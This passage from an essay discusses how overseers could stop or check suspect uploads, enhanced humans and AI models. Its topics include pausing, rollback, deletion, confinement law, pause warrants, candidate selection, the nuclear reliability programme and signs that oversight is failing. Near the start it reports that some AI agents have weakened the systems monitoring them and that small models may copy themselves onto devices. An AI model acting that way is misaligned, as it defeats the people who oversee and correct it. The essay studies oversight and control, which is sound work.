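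### Stopping a suspect model

A government can stop a model too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that the US government switched off Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic objected as the model's owner, and nobody had to represent Fable 5 itself. By late November, the company's table listed the model as active.

If the suspected plotter is an engineered AI, its developer can halt the programs on its servers within minutes. Finding any copies elsewhere is harder. Anthropic says its experiments suggest that small AI models may soon be able to copy themselves onto ordinary devices such as Android televisions. Some AI agents have already weakened the systems that monitored them, so a developer can't assume that its records show everything a suspect model has done.

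Stopping a model also ends any conversations and tasks in progress, which Anthropic's promise to keep the weights doesn't cover. Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the full state of each instance of the most advanced systems when it ends, or enough information to reconstruct that state exactly. They think developers might reasonably use about 0.1% of their computing budget for this. Reconstruction is simple for a language model, because the weights and the text of a conversation largely determine the state, and a conversation as long as a novel fills less than a megabyte. The main objection to keeping the text is privacy, since it belongs to a customer who may want it deleted.

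### Pausing and restoring an upload

Technicians could stop the scientist's upload in four ways:

- They could pause it, by saving its complete state and halting the program, and later start it again from the same instant.
- They could roll it back, by replacing the running upload with an earlier saved state.
- They could delete one copy while others survived.
- They could delete the last copy, including every backup.

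A pause is like a dreamless sleep in which the sleeper doesn't age, but it can still do harm. An upload that woke after ten years might find its children grown up and its spouse married to someone else. A paused upload would also depend completely on other people to wake it, and if nobody ever did, the pause would be the same as deletion for the upload.

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg warns that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". According to BioEdge, he argues that if it is wrong to unplug a human patient in a certain condition, it is also wrong to unplug an emulation in that condition. He expects this could leave researchers with many emulated "patients" who need a lot of resources and do nothing to improve the technology.

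Pausing a damaged upload and storing it would be a cheap alternative to caring for it. At 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes a snapshot and $20 a terabyte, the disks for one upload would cost $26,000 to $52,000. Somebody might later learn to repair the damage, so for an upload in constant distress, storage is probably kinder than running or deleting it. But many people with brain injuries enjoy their lives, and an upload with similar damage might prefer to live now rather than be paused until a cure arrives.

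Unlike a pause, a rollback erases whatever the upload has lived through since the backup. Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), imagines a conscious AI person called Shriya who backs herself up once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new body receives a backup that is five months old. The restored Shriya feels as if she has been asleep, and she has to retake her knitting course. If her last backup had been made when she was five years old, the accident would have been much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel asks whether death might therefore be a matter of degree.

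If restoring an upload from a backup harms it, how much the upload has experienced since the backup matters more than how much calendar time has passed. If an upload ran a thousand times faster than a brain, restoring a day-old copy would erase nearly three years of its experience.

Rollback also makes guilt harder to assign. If Shriya committed a crime in July and was then restored from a March backup, she could argue that had somebody installed that backup in a second body straight away, nobody would blame the second Shriya for what the first did in July. Her own case differs only in that the installation happened later. This is a good argument against punishing her, but it wouldn't reassure an overseer. A plotter's earlier self has the same character and will soon face the same circumstances, so it may well form the same plan. One of Schwitzgebel's readers makes a similar point, that a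 restored mind could repeat the mistake that destroyed it.

An overseer who does roll back an upload should save its later state first. The rollback then pauses one version and starts another without erasing anything, and the saved state preserves the evidence of the plot. But two minds now have a claim to the same job, savings and marriage.

### Deleting copies

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) describes a mountaineer who makes several backups of herself before a dangerous climb. She comes home unharmed and finds the backups an expensive nuisance. He asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither.

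Aaronson himself proposes a rule against irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He considers the destruction worse the longer they took to create and the harder they are to replace. He concludes that deleting the last copy of an emulated person should count as murder, while deleting a copy that could be restored from another is "at worst like property damage". He values this rule partly because it doesn't require anyone to find out whether emulations are conscious.

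The rule works well for backups that have never run. It protects running copies more than it first appears to, because each one starts having its own experiences as soon as it separates from the others. If a thousand copies of the scientist each ran a thousand times faster than a brain, together they would live through more than 2,700 years in a day. No two of those lives would be quite the same, so very few running copies would be spares.

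A more serious difficulty is that Aaronson explains why murder is wrong by what society loses, but murder also wrongs the victim. If one copy of the scientist begs the technicians not to delete it, they can't fully answer its plea by pointing out that another copy knows the same chemistry.

Bradley and Saad treat the deleted copies of Emma, the emulation in their story, as distinct persons who leave nothing behind. They also mention theories on which death is bad because of the life it takes away. On those theories, deleting a mind that could have lived indefinitely might be much worse for it than an ordinary death is for a human. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could make such deaths very common, because a company can immediately replace an obsolete mind with a newer one that earns more on the same hardware.

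Bradley and Saad don't think backups solve the problem. They argue that saving Emma at key moments would at best reduce wrongful destruction by increasing wrongful creation. They see no reasonable rule for when to save her, and they ask how anyone could ensure that the backups survive. Their last objection is the strongest, because a company that goes bankrupt stops paying for storage. The claim about wrongful creation is more doubtful, since a saved state that never runs has no experiences and may not be an additional person.

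Schwitzgebel also argues that secretly deleting Shriya's only backup would wrong her by putting her at risk, even if she never needed it and never found out. He imagines a fire in which rescuers can save either two ordinary humans or two AI persons with recent backups. Rescuers would probably choose the humans, but if people always made that choice, being irreplaceable would become a privilege. Police might also be quicker to use force against a suspect with a backup.

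The best argument for deleting the last copy of a plotter is that a thief or an accomplice could restart it. A less drastic option is to encrypt the file and divide the key among several courts, so that no single official could restart it. That should be enough in almost every case where the mind is likely to be a person. Deletion would still be a killing, but it would be much easier to defend if the mind were powerful enough for one theft to be catastrophic.

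### Confining an enhanced person

Doctors can keep a patient unconscious for weeks, but prolonged sedation is dangerous, and no American court orders it to prevent a crime. An overseer who wants to stop an enhanced person has to persuade a court to confine them. Three US Supreme Court decisions set out most of the rules for detaining people because of what they might do.

The first, *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), concerned Kenneth Donaldson, whom Florida had kept in a mental hospital for nearly fifteen years. A jury found that he was not dangerous to himself or others. The Court held that a state may not simply confine a mentally ill person who is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom.

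*United States v. Salerno* (1987) upheld a law that lets judges detain defendants before trial to protect the public. Prosecutors must charge the defendant with a serious crime and then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would keep other people safe. The defendant can have a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. Six of the nine justices thought these safeguards were enough.

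*Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) allowed Kansas to keep holding Leroy Hendricks after he had finished his prison sentence. Hendricks had molested children for decades and admitted that he couldn't control the urge under stress. The Court accepted his confinement because Kansas had to prove both that he was dangerous and that he had a mental abnormality that made the danger hard for him to control. A court also had to review his case every year.

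Extraordinary ability alone would not satisfy any of these rules. An IQ of 205 is not a mental illness or a crime, and an enhanced person who had one would probably have better self-control than most people. Prosecutors would also have to show more than that the person was dangerous. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Court refused to let a state keep a man in a mental hospital as dangerous once he was no longer mentally ill. Bradley and Saad make a similar moral argument, comparing destroying Emma for what she might do to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could cause a catastrophe.

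Quarantine is the nearest exception, but an infected person can spread a disease without meaning to. An enhanced person's intelligence harms people only if that person or someone else chooses to use it for harm, and criminal courts exist to judge such choices.

The suspect's abilities would matter much more once prosecutors had a real case. If they charged the suspect with conspiracy, the judge would have to decide whether any conditions of release could protect the public. An ankle monitor and a computer ban that might be enough for an ordinary conspirator might be useless against someone who could talk a neighbour into sending messages. The same talent would help in prison, where the suspect would still be awake, planning and talking to guards, so confinement is a much weaker way to stop a mind than pausing it.

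Police may use force without waiting for a judge, but only against a pressing danger. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned an unarmed fifteen-year-old whom a Memphis officer shot and killed as he fled a burglary. The Supreme Court ruled that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think the suspect threatens death or serious injury. A plot to seize control might not look like such a threat until it was nearly complete, and a clever plotter would try to leave as little time as possible between that point and success, so lawful force might come too late.

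### The time before a hearing

Judges and suspects have always experienced time at the same rate, but uploads would change that. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, and perhaps millions.

If a court needs 30 days to hear the case against an upload running 1,000 times faster than a brain, the upload lives through about 82 years before the judge decides. If it is free during that time, it has a lifetime to hide its plan, copy itself or carry the plan out. If the overseer confines it but leaves it running, it spends those 82 years confined before anyone has decided whether it did anything wrong. Shorter delays don't solve the problem. US federal prosecutors can usually get up to three working days to prepare for a detention hearing while the suspect stays in custody, and three days would be about eight years for this upload.

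The overseer couldn't give fair warning either. A minute's notice would give the upload almost 17 hours to prepare.

The only workable approach may therefore be to pause the upload first and hold the hearing afterwards. This stops the plot and spares an innocent upload the 82 years. American courts already act before a hearing in some emergencies. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without telling the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm, but the order normally expires within 14 days and the judge must hold a hearing as soon as possible.

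A paused upload can't speak to a lawyer or answer questions, so technicians would have to restart it before the hearing. They could run it at human speed inside a closed system. Gizmodo asks whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. Here, running in real time would let the upload follow the hearing as any defendant does, and would remove the speed that made it so hard to monitor.

### Terms for a fair pause

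A pause that comes before the hearing is easy to abuse, because the suspect can't complain about it or even know that it is happening. A legislature that recognised uploads as persons would need at least these rules:

- A judge should approve the pause, and not the company that runs the upload, since the company may want to silence a troublesome worker.
- The technicians should save the upload's complete state and give the court and the upload's lawyer a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing any part of the file would change the code, so the lawyer could tell whether anyone had edited the upload.
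- Nobody should run the saved state without a separate order. Otherwise investigators could start a thousand secret copies, interrogate them all and delete them, while the official upload was supposedly asleep.
- The order should expire after a few days unless a judge renews it. If somebody simply forgot to renew it, the upload should wake at human speed in the closed system, because an automatic release could free a real plotter.
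- An upload that the court clears should get compensation.

Bostrom and Shulman would consider compensating even misaligned AI systems, so an innocent upload would have a stronger claim. Many legal systems already compensate people who were wrongly detained. Germany, for example, pays them 75 euros for each day, on top of their financial losses. A daily rate fits a paused upload badly because the upload has experienced none of the days, though it has still lost wages and may have missed events such as a daughter's wedding.

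The upload's other copies are harder to deal with. If the scientist had 200 copies running and one of them sent the odd messages, pausing only that one might leave 199 accomplices running. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances may share some rights and responsibilities, much as a person today answers for what they did last year. This is reasonable for copies that separated after the plan began. A copy that separated earlier may never have thought of the plan, and the judge should ask for some evidence about that copy before pausing it for more than a day or two.

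American law requires stronger evidence for greater intrusions. Police need probable cause to arrest someone, but only reasonable suspicion to stop them briefly in the street. A three-day pause would intrude less on an upload than an arrest does on a person, so a court could fairly allow it on weaker evidence. Odd messages and unexplained purchases of computing power might be enough to pause an upload while investigators searched the machines it had rented. The same evidence against an enhanced person might justify only a few minutes of questioning in the street, and the suspect would be free not to answer.

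## Overseeing by consent and through institutions

People often agree to things that nobody could lawfully force on them. A scientist who wants an upload or a brain implant needs a laboratory's help, and the laboratory can set conditions before it starts. Overseers have the most bargaining power at that point, because the scientist still has ordinary abilities and the overseers can still refuse.

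### Choosing who goes first

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that an upload would soon become superintelligent, so they want the project to choose the first person very carefully. They propose three stages, drawing partly on how American astronauts were selected. The project would advertise worldwide and screen out anyone under 21, over 65 or with a brain injury. The remaining applicants would fill in long, deliberately tedious questionnaires about their personality and values, to put off anyone without a serious interest. The finalists would then live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, which would show how they behaved from day to day and give them time to back out.

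Feygin and colleagues want candidates for uploading to be compassionate and content, and to care about humanity in general and little about power. They would exclude people with convictions for violence or diagnoses such as narcissistic personality disorder. The project's own staff and their relatives could not apply, because they might feel pressure to volunteer. Ideally, the first uploads would be a team of AI safety researchers, which would reduce the risk from any one of them going rogue.

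The weakness of the shared house is that every applicant knows what the researchers hope to see. Someone who wanted power would have a strong reason to be charming for a year. A person's behavior before anyone was judging them is better evidence, and *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests looking for long careers of helping others and interviewing friends and relatives. A commenter on the essay would add a record of keeping promises, especially costly ones kept without expecting a reward. The commenter fears that kindness alone could go wrong as a mind becomes more intelligent, because a very intelligent and kind person might decide that happier new beings deserved the world's resources more than existing people. A commitment to existing people would rule that out. The essay's author agreed, but could name only Eliezer Yudkowsky as someone they were confident had shown such commitment,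 and had no principled way of finding others.

Even an excellent record of keeping promises comes from a life in which breaking them had consequences, so it can't show how the same person would behave when nobody could punish them.

Benson-Tilsen raises a more basic objection in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He doesn't assume that only good people would get the technology, because restricting access seems to him largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He thinks an inventor need not share a method at once but has a strong moral reason to share it, and that withholding it would cause justified conflict. This applies especially to genetic methods, since companies already sell embryo screening to parents who want to avoid disease, and society has a strong interest in equal access to it. A government that kept enhancement to itself might also frighten its rivals into building advanced AI faster.

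This objection mostly defeats selection for genetic enhancement, where parents would be choosing and the person would not yet exist. It has less force against selecting the first uploads, because scanning a human brain would probably be so expensive at first that a project could afford only a few scans, and somebody would have to choose whom to scan. Selection could therefore make the first years safer, but it would stop working as the price of scanning fell.

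### Going slowly and in groups

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan depends on slow enhancement and a well-designed institution. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they concede that any group working on superintelligence would face the usual problem of employees whose interests differ from their employer's, with far more at stake. They also say that a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades, and that the plan can't run alongside a race to build AI. An institution under pressure from a rival would be tempted to skip checks.

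A genetically enhanced child takes about twenty years to grow up, so that method is necessarily slow. An upload could become a thousand times faster as soon as somebody rented the machines, and only a rule would prevent it. Going slowly would let an institution raise ability in small steps, watch for a year after each one and stop at the first bad sign. This would catch a fault that grew gradually, such as increasing contempt for less able colleagues, but not somebody who deliberately behaved well until the last step.

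*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* recommends enhancing people in cohorts, so that no single superhuman mind develops in a strange direction because of its quirks or loneliness. Cohort members might also follow one another's arguments when an ordinary overseer couldn't. But they could conspire, and members with similar backgrounds could easily make the same mistake. Feygin and colleagues want the first uploads to come from many cultures, mainly so that more people would accept them, but that variety would also make shared mistakes less likely.

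### An earlier self as judge

The commenter who values kept promises also wants an upload to leave an earlier version of itself behind to judge each change, and suggests using several generations of judges. A very old version could advise a more recent one, which would decide whether to repeat an upgrade, or the versions could vote. The commenter thinks some version should be able to revise the rules so that they don't become an empty formality.

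Earlier versions are useful judges of new upgrades because small changes add up. Suppose each version accepts a successor that disagrees with it on up to 2 of 100 moral questions. After 20 upgrades, the newest version could disagree with the original on 40 of them. If the original also had to approve each upgrade, and accepted at most 10 disagreements, the process could stop after the fifth upgrade.

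But the original might be wrong about some of those questions, and people change their minds for good reasons as they learn more. The original would also find each new version harder to understand. If it had to rely on the newest version to explain why a change was an improvement, its approval would be a weak check.

An enhanced person has no earlier copy to restore, but could give somebody else a veto. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, and only his wife can revoke it. He asks her never to do so, even if he later begs her to. An enhanced person could similarly ask a trusted friend to control their access to computing power. The friend would need to resist the pleas of someone far more persuasive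 than the nobleman.

### Advantages in exchange for scrutiny

Dearnaley's bargain, in which uploads accept scrutiny or modification in return for advantages such as speed and copies, is a more general form of the laboratory's conditions. In *3. Uploading* he also considers forbidding these advantages, apart from harmless ones such as backups. He expects either policy to need a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. If he is right, the bargain can help only those who have already aligned a superintelligence.

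Human overseers might manage a cruder version of this, because an upload needs hardware to run fast and to copy itself. A government that licensed large data centres could check which uploads were renting them and cut off any that had broken their agreement. The threat would stop working once an upload owned machines abroad or could run on hardware that nobody was checking.

Dearnaley and one of his readers disagree about how much overseers need uploads' consent. Dearnaley argues that an advanced society has to treat people fairly, since even a few disaffected experts could do massive damage. The reader doubts that this holds for uploads, because somebody could switch off the troublemakers or copy them less often. The reader is right as long as people other than the uploads control the computers they run on. Without that control, overseers would have little besides fair treatment to offer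 uploads in return for their consent.

### Shared law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of powerful minds. In *Prefer Law To Values* he compares the future to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the inhabitants to respect property, whatever else they care about. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably beside vastly more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves. *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues from history that trade, contracts and treaties have let people live peacefully with strangers who looked and thought differently.

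*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why its author at first thought this unlikely, before partly coming to agree with Hanson. A powerful mind would seem to gain by taking people's property whenever the property was worth more to it, after the cost of taking it, than anything the owners could produce. Suppose someone's land is worth 100 to such a mind, the owner's work is worth 10, and taking the land costs 30. The mind gains 70 by theft and 10 by trade. If equally powerful minds would punish the theft, raising its cost to 95, the mind would gain only 5 by theft and would do better to trade.

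Hanson's law protects the weak only if there are several strong minds and they have reason to defend it. One of his readers objected that the law must also stop anyone from centralising power. This favours uploading a cohort over a single outstanding person, even a very good one.

*The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture announcement, gives another reason for doubt. It argues that people value law partly because they forget things, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate, and that agents without these limits have less reason to value it. An enhanced person would have fewer of these limits, but might still respect the law out of habit and affection. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that minds that truly wanted people to be happy would be far better than minds that merely traded with them. That is surely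 true, but it doesn't help an overseer who can't tell the two apart.

### Nuclear weapons staff

The United States already has a large group of people who accept unusual scrutiny in exchange for a dangerous kind of responsibility. Its Personnel Reliability Program covers those who handle nuclear weapons or the systems that control them, and ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes it as a current programme. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015):

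- An officer must interview each candidate personally and review a background investigation, health records and personnel file. Investigators repeat the background check every five years.
- Members must agree that officials may review records of their lives on and off duty, including medical, police, employment and credit records.
- They must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability.
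- The officer can suspend a member for three months at a time, up to a year, or start the process of removing them permanently. Losing confidence in the member is sufficient grounds for removal.
- A member facing removal gets written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the decision. The service can reinstate people once the problem has gone.

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds a drug test every calendar year for its military members.

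The services have used these powers regularly. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, gives yearly figures for 1975 to 1990 that add up to about 66,000 removals. The rate was highest in 1978, when the services removed 5,797 of 116,253 people, or 5.0%. In 1990 they removed 1,900 of 66,510, or 2.9%. Drug abuse was the largest cause over the whole period, at 30%. Abrams attributes most of the decline to drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy that began in 1981. The programme has since become much smaller. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports 10,603 people in it at the end of 2016, when the Air Force had a separate scheme for its guards.

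The nuclear staff who were removed had all passed the screening. If 20 carefully chosen researchers failed at 3% a year, about five would have to leave within ten years. The rate may not carry over, because most of the removals were for ordinary reasons such as drugs, which have little to do with seizing power. But the figures are a good reason not to rely on selection alone.

The programme also missed some very dangerous people. Between July 1989 and January 1990, three certified men with links to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed seven people. One of them, Shyam Drizpaul, helped operate the missile controls on a submarine. People knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody told his superiors. Recent reviews had found nothing wrong with any of the three. More inspections would not necessarily help. GAO reports that,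 according to reviews in 2014, frequent and intrusive inspections had led nuclear units to concentrate on the inspections to the detriment of reliability.

The programme could be very useful against the suspected plot. Its rules treat unexplained wealth as a warning sign, so an officer could suspend a member whose spending made no sense without proving a crime. If the enhanced person had accepted similar rules in return for a place in a laboratory, the laboratory could suspend that person the same afternoon over the odd messages and unexplained purchases, whereas a judge would need much more evidence to order detention.

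However, the suspension would apply only to the job. A missile officer who loses the post can no longer reach the missiles, so nearly all of the special danger is gone. An enhanced person who loses a laboratory job still has an IQ of 205 and can find another employer or work at home. An upload is more like the missile officer, because much of its power depends on machines that other people can take away.

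### Whether a promise binds the later self

Nuclear staff know roughly what they are agreeing to, but a scientist who accepted lifelong oversight before being uploaded or enhanced would be making a promise on behalf of a much more capable mind that might not want to keep it.

The rules on medical research favour the upload over the person who was scanned. Participants in US government-funded research may leave at any time without penalty. Feygin and colleagues think the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code for medical research, would cover the scanning and arguably any research on the resulting upload. They also say such research requires lifelong monitoring of the upload, which is hard to reconcile with a right to leave. They warn that a scientist who regretted being copied might be unable to withdraw, because ethical rules might forbid anyone to switch the copy off.

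A contract would not solve the problem of an enhanced person withdrawing consent to oversight. American courts do not order people to keep working for an employer, though they may award the employer damages. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime to leave a job while owing the employer an advance on wages. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified it. A lifelong promise to let an overseer read, edit and switch off one's mind would come close to such a sale. Military service is a partial exception, since the armed forces can punish deserters. But enlistment normally lasts for a fixed term, while the danger from an enhanced person would last as long as their enhanced abilities did.

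Advance directives look more promising. These are instructions about medical treatment that people write while well, to apply after they have lost the capacity to decide. Some people with bipolar disorder sign one asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they object at the time, and Washington State lets them make it irrevocable while they are incapacitated. The usual justification is that the earlier self understood the decision better. But an enhanced person's later self would understand it better than the person who signed, and a court would need a very good reason to enforce the directive over the later self's objection.

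The overseer could reply that the later self might be cleverer and worse. But the overseer would have to prove this, probably with the same inconclusive evidence that raised the suspicion.

Feygin and colleagues ask whether an upload must honour a contract that the original scientist signed with the researchers, and whether anyone could ethically terminate the upload for giving up the work. Any legal answer causes trouble for the overseer. An upload that is legally a different being from the scientist never signed the contract, while one that is legally the scientist did sign it but also has the scientist's right to change their mind.

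If an upload makes a promise before copying itself, every copy remembers making it and so has some moral reason to keep it. A promise that one copy makes after the copying doesn't bind the others, just as a woman's promise doesn't bind her twin. Copies could agree to act as a business partnership, in which each partner can commit the others to ordinary contracts, such as those for computing power, but can't sign away the others' personal freedom.

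Overseers would do better to ask for promises that can be enforced even if the later self breaks them. A court probably couldn't make an upload submit to inspection, but a data centre could lawfully stop renting it a thousand machines if it refused. For a person enhanced by an implant, the equivalent would be losing the implant, which would be harsher. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant that warned her of coming seizures, and she came to regard it as part of herself. When the company ran out of money, she tried to buy the implant but had to have it removed. If losing an enhancement hurts that much, someone who accepts inspection to keep it is barely free to refuse.

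### Signs of failure

Open refusal would be the easiest failure to notice, as when an enhanced researcher postpones a yearly review, asks for a different examiner or resigns. Some refusals would be innocent, and an institution that treated them all as signs of guilt would teach people to hide their objections. It should be more concerned if several members of a cohort withdrew in the same month than if one did.

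Overseers could also lose their data while everyone was still formally cooperating. An implant maker might close, or an upload might move to servers in another country. Families can stop answering letters, and no independent doctor has publicly reported on the health of the gene-edited children in China. A monthly exercise would reveal such losses early. The overseers would pick a day from the previous month and try to reconstruct what each mind had done, using only their own records. The records would be inadequate if the overseers had to ask the minds themselves.

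Dependence on the minds would be harder to notice because it would feel like success. Overseers might start using an enhanced researcher's software to check that researcher's work, or an institution might come to rely on one upload for most of its income. Benson-Tilsen describes a related danger for AI regulators. Most adults alive today would get little enhancement, so enhancement might speed up researchers much more than regulators, until the researchers could evade the rules.

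A useful test of dependence is whether the institution could dismiss any of its members and keep working. The nuclear programme removed about 4,000 people a year between 1975 and 1990 and kept working because the services could train replacements. An institution with 20 superhuman researchers might have nobody who could replace any of them. If it never removed anyone, that could mean that it had chosen well or that it had become too dependent on its researchers to remove them.
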